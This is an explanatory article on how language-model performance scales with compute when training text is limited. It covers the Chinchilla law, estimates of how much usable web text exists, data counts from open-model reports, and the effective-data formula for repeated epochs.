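# Training AI models on limited data: repeated epochs and the returns to compute

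## Compute, tokens and the scaling law for fresh data

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on a large body of writing, gradually adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts each next piece of text more accurately. Since about 2020, developers have improved them in large part by using more computation to train larger models on more text. Researchers describe this improvement with scaling laws, which are formulas they fit to many small training runs and use to predict how well a bigger run will do.

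The best-known scaling law assumes that the model never sees the same text twice. That assumption is becoming harder to satisfy because, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026), training compute is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text. This raises the question of how much extra compute improves a model if the supply of text stops growing.

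### The quantities

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, measured on text kept out of training. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 means that the correct token typically received a probability of about 13.5%. Some papers instead report loss as perplexity (e raised to the loss) or as bits per byte, which allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

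The size of a model is its number of parameters, N, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For data there are two counts, and much of the subject turns on keeping them apart. Unique tokens, U, are the distinct text available, each piece counted once. Tokens processed, D, are everything the model sees in training, repeats included. One pass over the dataset is an epoch, so a developer who makes R passes over the whole of it has D = R × U. Four epochs over 1 trillion unique tokens make 4 trillion processed tokens. (Some papers count only the repeats, R − 1, and would call this three repetitions.)

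Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The usual estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, and so

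C ≈ 6ND.

The approximation is good for ordinary models. When the Chinchilla team counted operations one by one for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, they got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, points out that the approximation may fail for models that read very long inputs, from 128,000 to a million tokens at once. D is the number of tokens processed, so a second pass over a page takes as much compute as the first.

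### The Chinchilla law

In 2022 a group at DeepMind trained over 400 language models, from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The formula is named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model the group later trained. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the preceding text never fully determines the next word in real writing. A/N^α is the loss added because a finite model cannot represent every pattern in language. This term shrinks as N grows, and the exponent α determines how quickly. B/D^β is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Theory determines only the general shape of the formula, and the five constants are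 found by fitting.

For a fixed budget C, a developer who wants a bigger model has to train it on fewer tokens, since N × D cannot exceed C/6. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law leaves a function of N alone, and setting its derivative to zero gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

In words, adding 1% to the model and adding 1% to the tokens cost the same compute, so at the best split they must lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N and D gives the allocation rule:

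N_opt = G (C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G) (C/6)^b,

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are about equal, a and b are both about one half. Ten times as much compute then calls for a model about 3.2 times as large and about 3.2 times as many tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter, D/N, stays constant. This was a large change from the earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had put a at 0.73, which implies a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text for the same increase in compute.

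Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with a similar amount of compute to Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The two runs also differed in optimiser and a few other details, so the different balance of parameters and tokens probably does not explain the whole gap.

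### How far to trust the coefficients

The constants published in 2022 were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They are now mainly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the data points from a figure in the paper and found that the published constants fit them badly. Those constants also imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both the 20 that Chinchilla used and the two other estimation methods in the same paper. The causes were mundane: rounding, and a fitting routine that stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team confirmed. The corrected fit is

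L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

and it restores a ratio of around 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later found that the ratio survives even a discrepancy of up to 15% in how the original paper counted parameters.

The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is not fixed. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an optimum of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two newer web datasets. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) collect published values of the exponent a. For ordinary web text, recent values range from about 0.45 to 0.59, depending on the dataset, the architecture and the fitting method. The form of the law is also only approximate. The formula requires a single data exponent, but when *On the origin of neural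 scaling laws* (2026) refitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, the exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. Specific numbers calculated from these constants are therefore less certain than the general behaviour the law describes.

### Tenfold compute, with and without new text

The formula 6ND gives Chinchilla a training budget of 5.9 × 10^23 operations. For that budget, the allocation rule with the corrected fit gives 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, close to what DeepMind used. The predicted loss is 1.974, of which 1.817 is E, 0.080 comes from the finite model size and 0.076 comes from the finite data.

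With ten times the compute, a developer with plenty of fresh text follows the rule and grows both the model and the data about threefold. A developer who has already used every available token, and who will not repeat any, can use the extra compute only by making the model ten times larger. The table extends both cases. Its losses are calculated from the fitted law, and nobody has trained these particular models.

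| Compute | Fresh text: parameters and tokens | Loss | Text frozen at 1.34 trillion tokens: parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 73 billion; 1.34 trillion | 1.974 | 73 billion | 1.974 |
| × 10 | 238 billion; 4.1 trillion | 1.921 | 730 billion | 1.930 |
| × 100 | 774 billion; 12.7 trillion | 1.886 | 7.3 trillion | 1.910 |
| × 1,000 | 2.5 trillion; 39 trillion | 1.863 | 73 trillion | 1.901 |
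| No limit | | 1.817 | | 1.894 |

These differences look tiny, but the same formula puts Gopher and Chinchilla only 0.026 apart.

The first tenfold increase is surprisingly forgiving. Without any new text it still lowers the loss by 0.044, against 0.053 with new text. The second gives 0.020 against 0.035, and the third 0.009 against 0.023. The reason is visible in the law. Growing N shrinks only the middle term, and once that term is small there is little left for compute to remove. With one pass over U unique tokens, the loss can never fall below

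E + B/U^β,

which here is 1.894. With fresh text, about 56 times the starting budget would be enough to reach that level. With frozen text no budget reaches it. Kaplan and colleagues had already reported the pattern in 2020: returns diminish when either N or D stays fixed while the other grows. (There is a mirror-image floor, E + A/N^α, for a model of fixed size with unlimited text.) At the start of the table the developer is compute-bound, in the sense that more compute is the cheapest way to a lower loss. Further down the frozen column the developer is data-bound.

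The models in the frozen column have very few tokens per parameter, 1.8 after the first tenfold step and 0.18 after the second. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because some had losses up to 70% higher than other runs of similar compute. The lower rows are therefore outside the range where the formula is known to work, and real models of that shape would probably do worse than the formula predicts. The 2022 constants and the corrected ones both imply a floor, but they put it at different heights above the best achievable loss. For the same 1.34 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.144 with the unrounded 2022 constants, nearly double the corrected 0.076.

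### Return and allocation

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) calls the two separate questions in this example return and allocation. Return is what a developer gains from additional compute, and allocation is how best to divide that compute. With unlimited fresh text, a developer can answer both questions with the Chinchilla law, and allocation means dividing compute between a larger model and more new tokens.

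When U is fixed, training on more tokens requires more epochs. Compute becomes C ≈ 6NRU, and the developer has to choose between raising N and raising R. For instance, the developer with 1.34 trillion tokens could train the 238-billion-parameter model from the second row for about three epochs, using exactly as much compute as the fresh-text run. If repeated tokens were as useful as new ones, the loss would be 1.921. If repetition neither helped nor harmed, the second and third epochs would be wasted, and the developer would do better with the larger model, at a loss of 1.930. Researchers often describe results between these extremes in terms of effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have given the same loss. The Chinchilla law cannot be used to estimate this amount because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs of less than one epoch, as they acknowledged. It also does not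 account for the possibility that repetition does harm through overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training text that do not carry over to new text.

The return on compute seems to matter more than how compute is split between model size and tokens, at least near the optimum. Czech and colleagues found that a common fitting method, applied to the published runs behind Meta's Llama 3, overestimates the best number of tokens by about 60%, but that this error wastes only 6.5% of the training budget. A developer can therefore get the split noticeably wrong and waste little compute, whereas no choice of model size can bring the loss below the single-epoch floor. The return also matters to forecasters and regulators, who often infer what a model can do from the compute used to train it.

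### Why one epoch became normal

Repeating data is standard in most of machine learning, and it was once standard for language models too. Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, lists 100 epochs for the first GPT model and 40 for BERT, both from 2018. He argued that this was a waste because the web held far more text than anyone was using, and collecting it cost little compared with the tens of thousands of dollars then spent on a training run.

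His main experiment trained a 45-million-parameter model for 65,000 steps in two ways, with ten passes over 45 million tokens or one pass over 450 million. The single-pass model matched the best loss from repeated data after about 20,000 steps, a 3.3-fold speedup. The speedup was 1.9-fold for a model with 18 million parameters. He saw no overfitting in a single pass, and dropout, a standard technique for preventing it, only slowed training. These models are very small, but the underlying argument does not depend much on scale. Training on a repeated token takes the same 6N operations as training on a new one, and there is little reason to expect the model to learn more from it, so one epoch is the better use of compute as long as new text is nearly free.

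The scaling advice of the time made text look plentiful. Under the rule of Kaplan and colleagues, the data needed for efficient training grew only as C^0.27, where C is compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute required less than seven times as much text. Several of the largest models of the next two years, including GPT-3 and Gopher, used about 300 billion tokens, and according to Muennighoff and colleagues, most large language models before 2023 trained for a single epoch. Chinchilla still repeated some sources, passing over Wikipedia 3.4 times and its main collection of web pages 1.24 times, while using only about a fifth of its news articles.

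Chinchilla's allocation rule weakened the case for training for a single epoch, because it calls for training data to grow roughly as the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. A developer can keep to one epoch at those sizes only if that much usable text exists.

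## How much text exists and how much training needs

The web almost certainly holds 21 trillion usable tokens, but it is much less clear whether it holds 216 trillion. That depends mostly on what a developer counts as usable text, and published estimates have changed a great deal since 2022.

### From web pages to tokens

The standard estimate of how much text exists comes from *Will we run out of data?*, a paper that Villalobos, Ho and colleagues wrote for the research institute Epoch AI in 2022 and rewrote in 2024. The 2024 version estimates that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Samples from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, suggest that an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Combining these central values gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's own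 median, from a simulation that accounts for uncertainty in each input, is 510 trillion, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that range comes from uncertainty in the page count.

Two other counts help bracket this figure. Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion tokens according to the same paper, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts it at over 100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Adding up uploads over the years gives an upper figure of 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including the parts that search engines cannot reach.

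A developer would not want to train on all of this text. Villalobos and colleagues judged from two filtering studies that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is usable without a significant loss of performance. Of 510 trillion tokens, that leaves roughly 50 trillion to 200 trillion. They then multiplied the stock by up to five to allow for several epochs, based on experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues. In a 2024 summary, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues put the resulting "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Because this figure already includes the benefit of repetition, around 100 trillion is a more appropriate figure to compare with a single-epoch run.

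Practical experience points to the lower part of the 10% to 40% range. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the filtering of 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Filters for spam, length, language and similar properties removed 84.6% of them, partly because the team kept only English. Of the remaining documents, 67% were exact copies, and deduplication removed three quarters in total. This left 9.7 billion documents containing 8.1 trillion tokens. If about half of Common Crawl's text is English, those tokens are an eighth of the English total. The same yield across the indexed web would give about 60 trillion tokens.

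### The forecasts of 2022 and 2024

Epoch AI's first forecast was more pessimistic. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, expected developers to exhaust high-quality English text in 2024. They projected demand separately from past dataset sizes and from expected compute, and both 90% intervals ended before 2026. For low-quality text, the two medians were 2032 and 2040.

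That forecast assumed a stock of only about 10 trillion high-quality tokens, half of it from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages could match or beat curated text, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from several epochs raised it by another factor of two to five. This second increase comes from reusing text, not from finding more, so it is only as reliable as the repetition experiments behind it.

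The 2024 version gives a median exhaustion date of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Villalobos and colleagues define exhaustion as the point when a single training run uses a dataset as large as the whole effective stock, and they expect that run to take about 5 × 10^28 operations. The interval is only six years wide, despite a tenfold uncertainty in the stock, because demand grows quickly. Datasets for notable language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold larger stock would last only 2.6 years longer.

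The 2024 estimate still seems to be current. None of the reports listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page between April and November 2026 revises it, and *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) still cites it for the claim that the stock grows more slowly than training sets. Demand may have fallen behind the projection, though. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 implies 58 trillion in 2026, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024, so the growth between the two models was about 1.5-fold a year. At that pace, datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2032. This comparison covers only open models, and several leading developers that do not publish their dataset sizes may well use more.

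### How many tokens a compute budget calls for

The demand side follows from the formulas of the previous section. At 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20. Putting this into C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 6D²/20, and therefore

D ≈ √(20C/6).

At about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens and a model of 0.9 trillion parameters. Ten times as much compute needs about 58 trillion tokens. For some newer web datasets, the best ratio is 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, which would lower these token counts by about a quarter.

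Developers usually go well beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model costs less to run. Training a smaller model for longer than is compute-optimal is called overtraining. At five times the optimal ratio, or 100 tokens per parameter, a developer with the same compute trains on about 2.2 (√5) times as many tokens. Villalobos and colleagues considered fivefold overtraining a reasonable assumption and found that it would exhaust the stock of text about a year sooner. They also calculated that a developer who expects heavy use of a model might profit from a ratio up to 100 times the optimum. At that ratio, datasets would have matched the effective stock by 2025. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version was trained at close to 100 times the optimum.

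Sparse architectures further increase the demand for text. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks called experts, so training compute depends on the number of active parameters, not the total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. Its 33 trillion training tokens work out to 21 per total parameter, which looks ordinary, but 670 per active parameter. The Chinchilla rule comes from dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so it does not determine which ratio a developer should hold fixed. The last column of the table assumes that a developer keeps DeepSeek's proportions while scaling up.

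| Training compute | Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | Dense, 100 tokens per parameter | Sparse, in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 5.8 trillion | 13 trillion | 34 trillion |
| 10^26 | 18 trillion | 41 trillion | 106 trillion |
| 10^27 | 58 trillion | 129 trillion | 335 trillion |
| 10^28 | 183 trillion | 408 trillion | 1,060 trillion |

With 100 trillion usable tokens and no repetition, a dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter runs out of fresh text at about 3 × 10^27 operations. At 100 tokens per parameter this happens at 6 × 10^26, and with DeepSeek's proportions, at about 9 × 10^25. The choice of architecture and training length moves the limit by a factor of more than 30. Uncertainty about the stock of text also matters, because compute rises with the square of the tokens when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. For the dense model at 20 tokens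 per parameter, a stock of 50 trillion tokens puts the limit at 7.5 × 10^26, and a stock of 200 trillion puts it at 1.2 × 10^28.

A developer with less text than these amounts can still train a larger model. Epoch AI's rough calculation suggests that, with a dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could deliver gains equivalent to about another 100-fold increase in compute before the gains level off.

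### What open models document

Recent reports on open models give enough detail to check this arithmetic. Besides DeepSeek and Olmo, two useful examples are the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project that builds open models. The last column shows how many tokens the 20-per-parameter rule gives for the same compute, counting only active parameters for the sparse models.

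| Model | Active parameters | Tokens processed | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens under the rule of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B (dense) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 170 | 1.9 trillion |
| LLM-jp-4 8B (dense) | 8.6 billion | 10.5 trillion | 1,220 | 1.3 trillion |
| Beam (sparse) | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 1,020 | 3.3 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (sparse) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 5.7 trillion |
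| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (sparse) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 2.9 trillion |

All five used between 3 and 11 times as many tokens as the rule suggests. These figures count tokens processed, and the amount of distinct text can be much smaller. Reflection reports that Beam processed 23.8 trillion tokens from 13.7 trillion unique ones, an average of 1.73 epochs. Repetition varied widely between sources. Beam was trained on its code 2.32 times and its science and technical text 2.11 times, but on only 71% of the non-English web text, once. Reflection reproduced this repetition in its small test runs by shrinking the dataset in proportion to the length of each run, so that a test model repeated each source about as often as the final model would.

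The Olmo team repeated some text even though it had more than it needed. Its pool contained 9.3 trillion tokens and its final mix 5.9 trillion, but the mix includes an average of three copies of the code (137 billion tokens became 409 billion) and about 4.5 copies of the mathematical web pages (34 billion became 152 billion). Web pages as a whole shrank from 8.1 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. The team sorted these pages by topic and quality, dropped the worst and included up to seven copies of the best. In one example, it dropped the bottom 40% and included the top 5% seven times. When the team drew 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion, it found that several copies of the best 5% plus single copies of other documents worked better than one copy of the best quarter, so it chose this approach.

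*Olmo 3* nevertheless describes the full 5.9-trillion-token schedule as one epoch, because it counts passes over a mix that already contains the copies. A model reported as trained for "one epoch" may therefore have seen some documents more than once. The relation D = R × U assumes the same R for every document, which suits controlled experiments better than production runs.

LLM-jp made similar choices. It gave the 8.9 trillion English web tokens with the lowest educational scores a sampling weight of zero, the better English and most Japanese web text a weight of 4, and books, encyclopedias, academic papers, mathematics and code mostly a weight of 8. These weights are relative rates, not epochs. Over 10.5 trillion tokens, a weight of 4 means a little under two passes through the data, and a weight of 8 a little under four. Some developers also add text written by other models. The *Arcee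 Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mix with over 8 trillion generated tokens.

### Scarcity by language and subject

A developer who needs a particular kind of text has far less available than the global total. LLM-jp collected Japanese text as broadly as it could, from web crawls, patents, newspapers, parliamentary minutes and government archives, and gathered about 645 billion tokens. The English web text in the same corpus comes to 17 trillion tokens before filtering, about 27 times as much. At 20 tokens per parameter, 645 billion tokens are enough to train a model of 32 billion parameters for a single pass, which takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. A developer who trained only on Japanese would therefore run out of fresh text with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to exhaust the whole web. Smaller languages have even less text. *MoganBert-TR*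 (2026) trained a Turkish model with two passes over a corpus of 108 billion tokens, of which about 73% was Turkish.

*China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), an August 2026 article in The Next Web, reports a shortage of high-quality Chinese text. By the count Stan cites, Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English and 5% for Japanese. Large platforms such as WeChat and Douyin do not share their text with outside developers, and some publishers have begun to forbid training on theirs. In June the Chinese government announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028.

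The shortage is probably real, but 1.3% seems a poor measure of it. The percentages suggest that there is more Japanese text than Chinese, but by LLM-jp's count, the public multilingual web dataset FineWeb2 contains 567 billion tokens of Chinese and 216 billion of Japanese. A lack of Chinese text also doesn't leave Chinese developers short of text in general, as DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens show. It is more likely to affect how well their models answer questions about China and write Chinese.

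Mathematical text is scarce in every language. Olmo's mathematical web pages and its papers from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, total 55 billion tokens, or 0.6% of its pool. The amount of code is harder to judge because it depends strongly on the standard for inclusion. Olmo's collection, which keeps only code with educational value, has 137 billion tokens. LLM-jp counts 720 billion in The Stack v2, the larger public dataset from which Olmo's collection comes, and Reflection assembled 3.6 trillion for Beam. All three teams repeated or upweighted their code, so they evidently wanted more than they had.

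### What a stock estimate leaves out

The largest omission is private text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social platforms hold around a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens of text, and messaging apps about the same. They doubted that developers could use much of it, because the people who wrote it did not expect companies to train on it, the legal obstacles are serious, and competing companies each hold only part of it. Even if one developer had all of it, that would delay running out of text by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write new text also looks impractical at this scale. Ten million people writing full-time could produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

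The amount of good text available depends partly on the tools used to find it, so better extraction can increase the supply without any new writing. Reflection tested a widely used set of web filters on the scientific, mathematical and programming pages in its final dataset. The filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each area, about 1.8 trillion in total, although Reflection considered the text good enough to train on.

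Token counts also do not measure how much a model learns from each token. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that improved methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year (95% interval 1.3 to 6.3). Some of that improvement comes from better use of data, but they could not tell how much.

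## Experiments that treat repeated tokens as discounted fresh tokens

The fivefold allowance for repetition in the stock estimate rests mainly on a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, which also appeared in a journal version in 2025. They trained more than 400 language models, most of them on repeated text, and summarised the results in a formula that counts repeated tokens as a smaller number of fresh ones. Later work tends to either use this formula or replace it. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), for example, uses it to compare two types of language model.

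### Two kinds of experiment

The models had between 10 million and about 9 billion parameters. The longest runs processed 900 billion tokens, and some runs made up to 1,500 passes over a small dataset. Most runs used C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. The team repeated the whole dataset, reshuffled it after each epoch, and drew every smaller dataset from the larger ones, so that runs with different amounts of unique text stayed comparable. They measured loss on held-out text because loss on the training text keeps falling as a model memorises it.

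One set of experiments fixed the amount of unique data and varied the model size and number of epochs. The team trained 93 models on 100 million tokens, 34 on 400 million and 37 on 1.5 billion. Larger models and more epochs greatly lowered the loss. With 100 million tokens, the model that the Chinchilla rule recommends for a single pass reached a loss of 8.10, and the best model reached 3.72. With 400 million tokens the loss fell from 6.10 to 3.26, and with 1.5 billion from 4.36 to 2.86. The best model on the smallest dataset used 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as the recommended one, and therefore more than a thousand times the compute.

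These gains probably overstate how much a model can learn from a second or third pass over the same data. Muennighoff and colleagues updated their smaller models once per 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a single pass over 100 million tokens is only about 190 updates. A model has barely started to learn after so few updates, and part of the improvement comes simply from training for longer.

In the other set of experiments, which is more informative about large models, the team fixed the compute and the model size and varied the amount of unique text. They used three budgets: 9.3 × 10^20 operations (2.8 billion parameters and 55 billion tokens), 2.1 × 10^21 (4.2 billion and 84 billion) and 9.3 × 10^21 (8.7 billion and 178 billion). For each budget, they trained one model on fresh text only and seven on smaller datasets repeated 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 14 or 44 times to reach the same total number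 of tokens.

Loss rose with every reduction in unique text, but only slightly at first. The 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss 0.5% higher than the one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. The team also tested the models on 19 language tasks. The table gives the scores of the C4 models, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

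| Epochs | 2.8 billion parameters | 4.2 billion parameters | 8.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| 7 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| 14 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| 44 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

Scores do not decline consistently up to four epochs, but they are too noisy to rule out a small decline. The first two columns average five models each, but the last column shows single models, and the 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for three epochs scored only 24.3, well below the one trained for four. Tests on OSCAR, a noisier web collection, gave a similar pattern.

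### The effective-data formula

To turn these results into a scaling law, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass over the data is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before it. Call that fraction δ. The first pass over U unique tokens counts in full, the second counts as (1 − δ)U fresh tokens, the third as (1 − δ)²U, and so on. After R epochs the effective data, D′, is

D′ = U[1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1)].

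This is a geometric series, and its sum is

D′ = U[1 + ((1 − δ)/δ) × (1 − (1 − δ)^(R−1))].

The team then defined R* = (1 − δ)/δ. If δ is small, 1 − δ is close to e^(−1/R*), which gives the form that they use:

D′ = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))].

When R is small compared with R*, D′ is almost equal to RU, so repeated text is nearly as good as new text. As R grows, D′ approaches U(1 + R*) and never exceeds it. The fitted value of R* is 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. With R* rounded to 15, the formula gives these values:

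| Epochs | Effective data, in multiples of U | Value of the last epoch (fresh text = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 32 | 14.1 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 15.8 | 0.02 |
| No limit | 16 | 0 |

Chai and Xiong measured the value for the second epoch directly on newer models and got 0.87 to 1.02, which supports the earlier figure. The fivefold multiplier in the stock estimate corresponds to between five and six epochs.

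The study's other well-known number, 16 epochs, comes from the constant R*, not from a visible turning point in the experiments. Muennighoff and colleagues describe R* as roughly the "half-life" of repeated data and conclude that repetition brings meaningful gains up to about 16 epochs. Strictly, the value of one more epoch halves after about 10 repeats and falls to 37% of its original level after 15 repeats, or 16 epochs. In the formula, the value declines smoothly through that point, and none of the fixed-compute runs had between 14 and 44 epochs.

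### The matching discount for parameters

Repeated text is only half of the law. The Chinchilla formula credits a larger model with the same reduction in loss whether it trains on a trillion tokens or on one. To correct this, Muennighoff and colleagues also discounted parameters. Let N_U be the model size that the Chinchilla rule recommends for one pass over U tokens, about one parameter for every 20 tokens. A model of that size or smaller counts in full. For a larger one, the effective number of parameters is

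N′ = N_U[1 + P*(1 − e^(−(N/N_U − 1)/P*))],

where P* is a second fitted constant. Its value is 5.3, so extra parameters lose their value about three times as fast as extra epochs, and no model counts for more than 6.3 times N_U. The loss is then the Chinchilla formula with N′ and D′ in place of N and D:

L = 1.87 + 521/N′^0.353 + 1488/D′^0.353.

The three large constants and the exponent come from a separate fit to 54 of DeepMind's runs on C4. Only R* and P* come from the repetition experiments.

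The figure of 3.7 for four epochs leaves out the law's parameter discount, which also affects the predicted loss. The suitable model size for a single pass over 44 billion tokens is about 2.2 billion parameters, so the 8.7-billion-parameter model is oversized under the law. For this run the law predicts a loss about 0.7% higher than with fresh text, reasonably close to the measured 0.5%. Nearly three quarters of the predicted increase comes from the parameter term.

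The measured gap of 0.5% is about 0.01 in loss, somewhat under half the difference that the corrected Chinchilla fit predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. The gap is small, but on the C4 curve for fresh text, it is comparable to losing almost a fifth of the training data: the same model would show it if it trained on about 145 billion fresh tokens instead of 178 billion. By that measure, four epochs were worth about 3.3 epochs of new text.

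### What the law implies for a fixed stock of text

The next table is for the same developer, who has 1.34 trillion tokens and a starting budget equal to Chinchilla's. It combines the two discounts with the corrected Chinchilla fit and uses the best division of compute between model size and epochs. The losses are illustrative because R* and P* come from much smaller models and a different dataset.

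| Compute | Loss with fresh text | Best split with 1.34 trillion tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 10 | 1.921 | 3.6 epochs, 200 billion parameters | 1.924 |
| × 100 | 1.886 | 14 epochs, 510 billion parameters | 1.897 |
| × 1,000 | 1.863 | 50 epochs, 1.5 trillion parameters | 1.888 |
| No limit | 1.817 | | 1.887 |

For the first tenfold increase in compute, repeating text works almost as well as adding new text. If the developer enlarged only the model and repeated no text, the loss would be 1.938. The next tenfold increase delivers about three quarters of the benefit it would with fresh text, and the one after that well under half. Under this law, even unlimited compute on 1.34 trillion tokens does no better than roughly a hundredfold increase in compute with fresh text.

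The table also shows why Muennighoff and colleagues advise developers to add epochs faster than parameters. At first neither discount matters much, so epochs and parameters should grow together, as in the Chinchilla rule. Once the model is several times larger than N_U, adding parameters helps noticeably less than using the same compute for more passes over the data.

The team tested this advice once at scale, with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 operations. The model sized by the ordinary Chinchilla rule had 8.67 billion parameters, trained for 7.1 epochs and reached a loss of 2.376. The model sized by the new law was 27% smaller, at 6.34 billion parameters, and reached a lower loss of 2.359 after 9.7 epochs.

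This supports the direction of the advice, but it is a single pair of runs. With the published constants, the law predicts that the smaller model's loss should be only about 0.001 lower, but the measured difference was 0.017. The law also predicts losses near 2.23 for both models, which is clearly too low. When plotting predictions against the fixed-compute runs, the team shifted the curves to match the single-epoch results. The smaller model also scored higher on the language tasks, 25.9 against 23.5, but nearly 90% of this difference comes from two tasks with 56 and 277 test questions.

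Muennighoff and colleagues used the same reasoning to criticise Galactica, a model for scientific text. Its developers trained 120 billion parameters for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion unique tokens, and stopped after validation loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar rises at the start of new epochs in their own runs, but the loss soon began falling again. They used their law to recommend 40 billion parameters and 12.75 epochs for the same compute. They consider the exact numbers unreliable for Galactica because they fitted the law to ordinary web text.

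### How firm the constants are

The experiments determine the value of the first few epochs much better than they determine the ceiling. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted several versions of the law to the same 182 runs. The version they chose, given above, explains 78% of the variation in loss, against 14% for a Chinchilla formula that treats repeated tokens as new. A version that discounts only data, not parameters, explains 74% and gives R* = 2.9. A version that keeps the exact geometric series for both data and parameters explains 81% and gives δ = 0.0104 for data.

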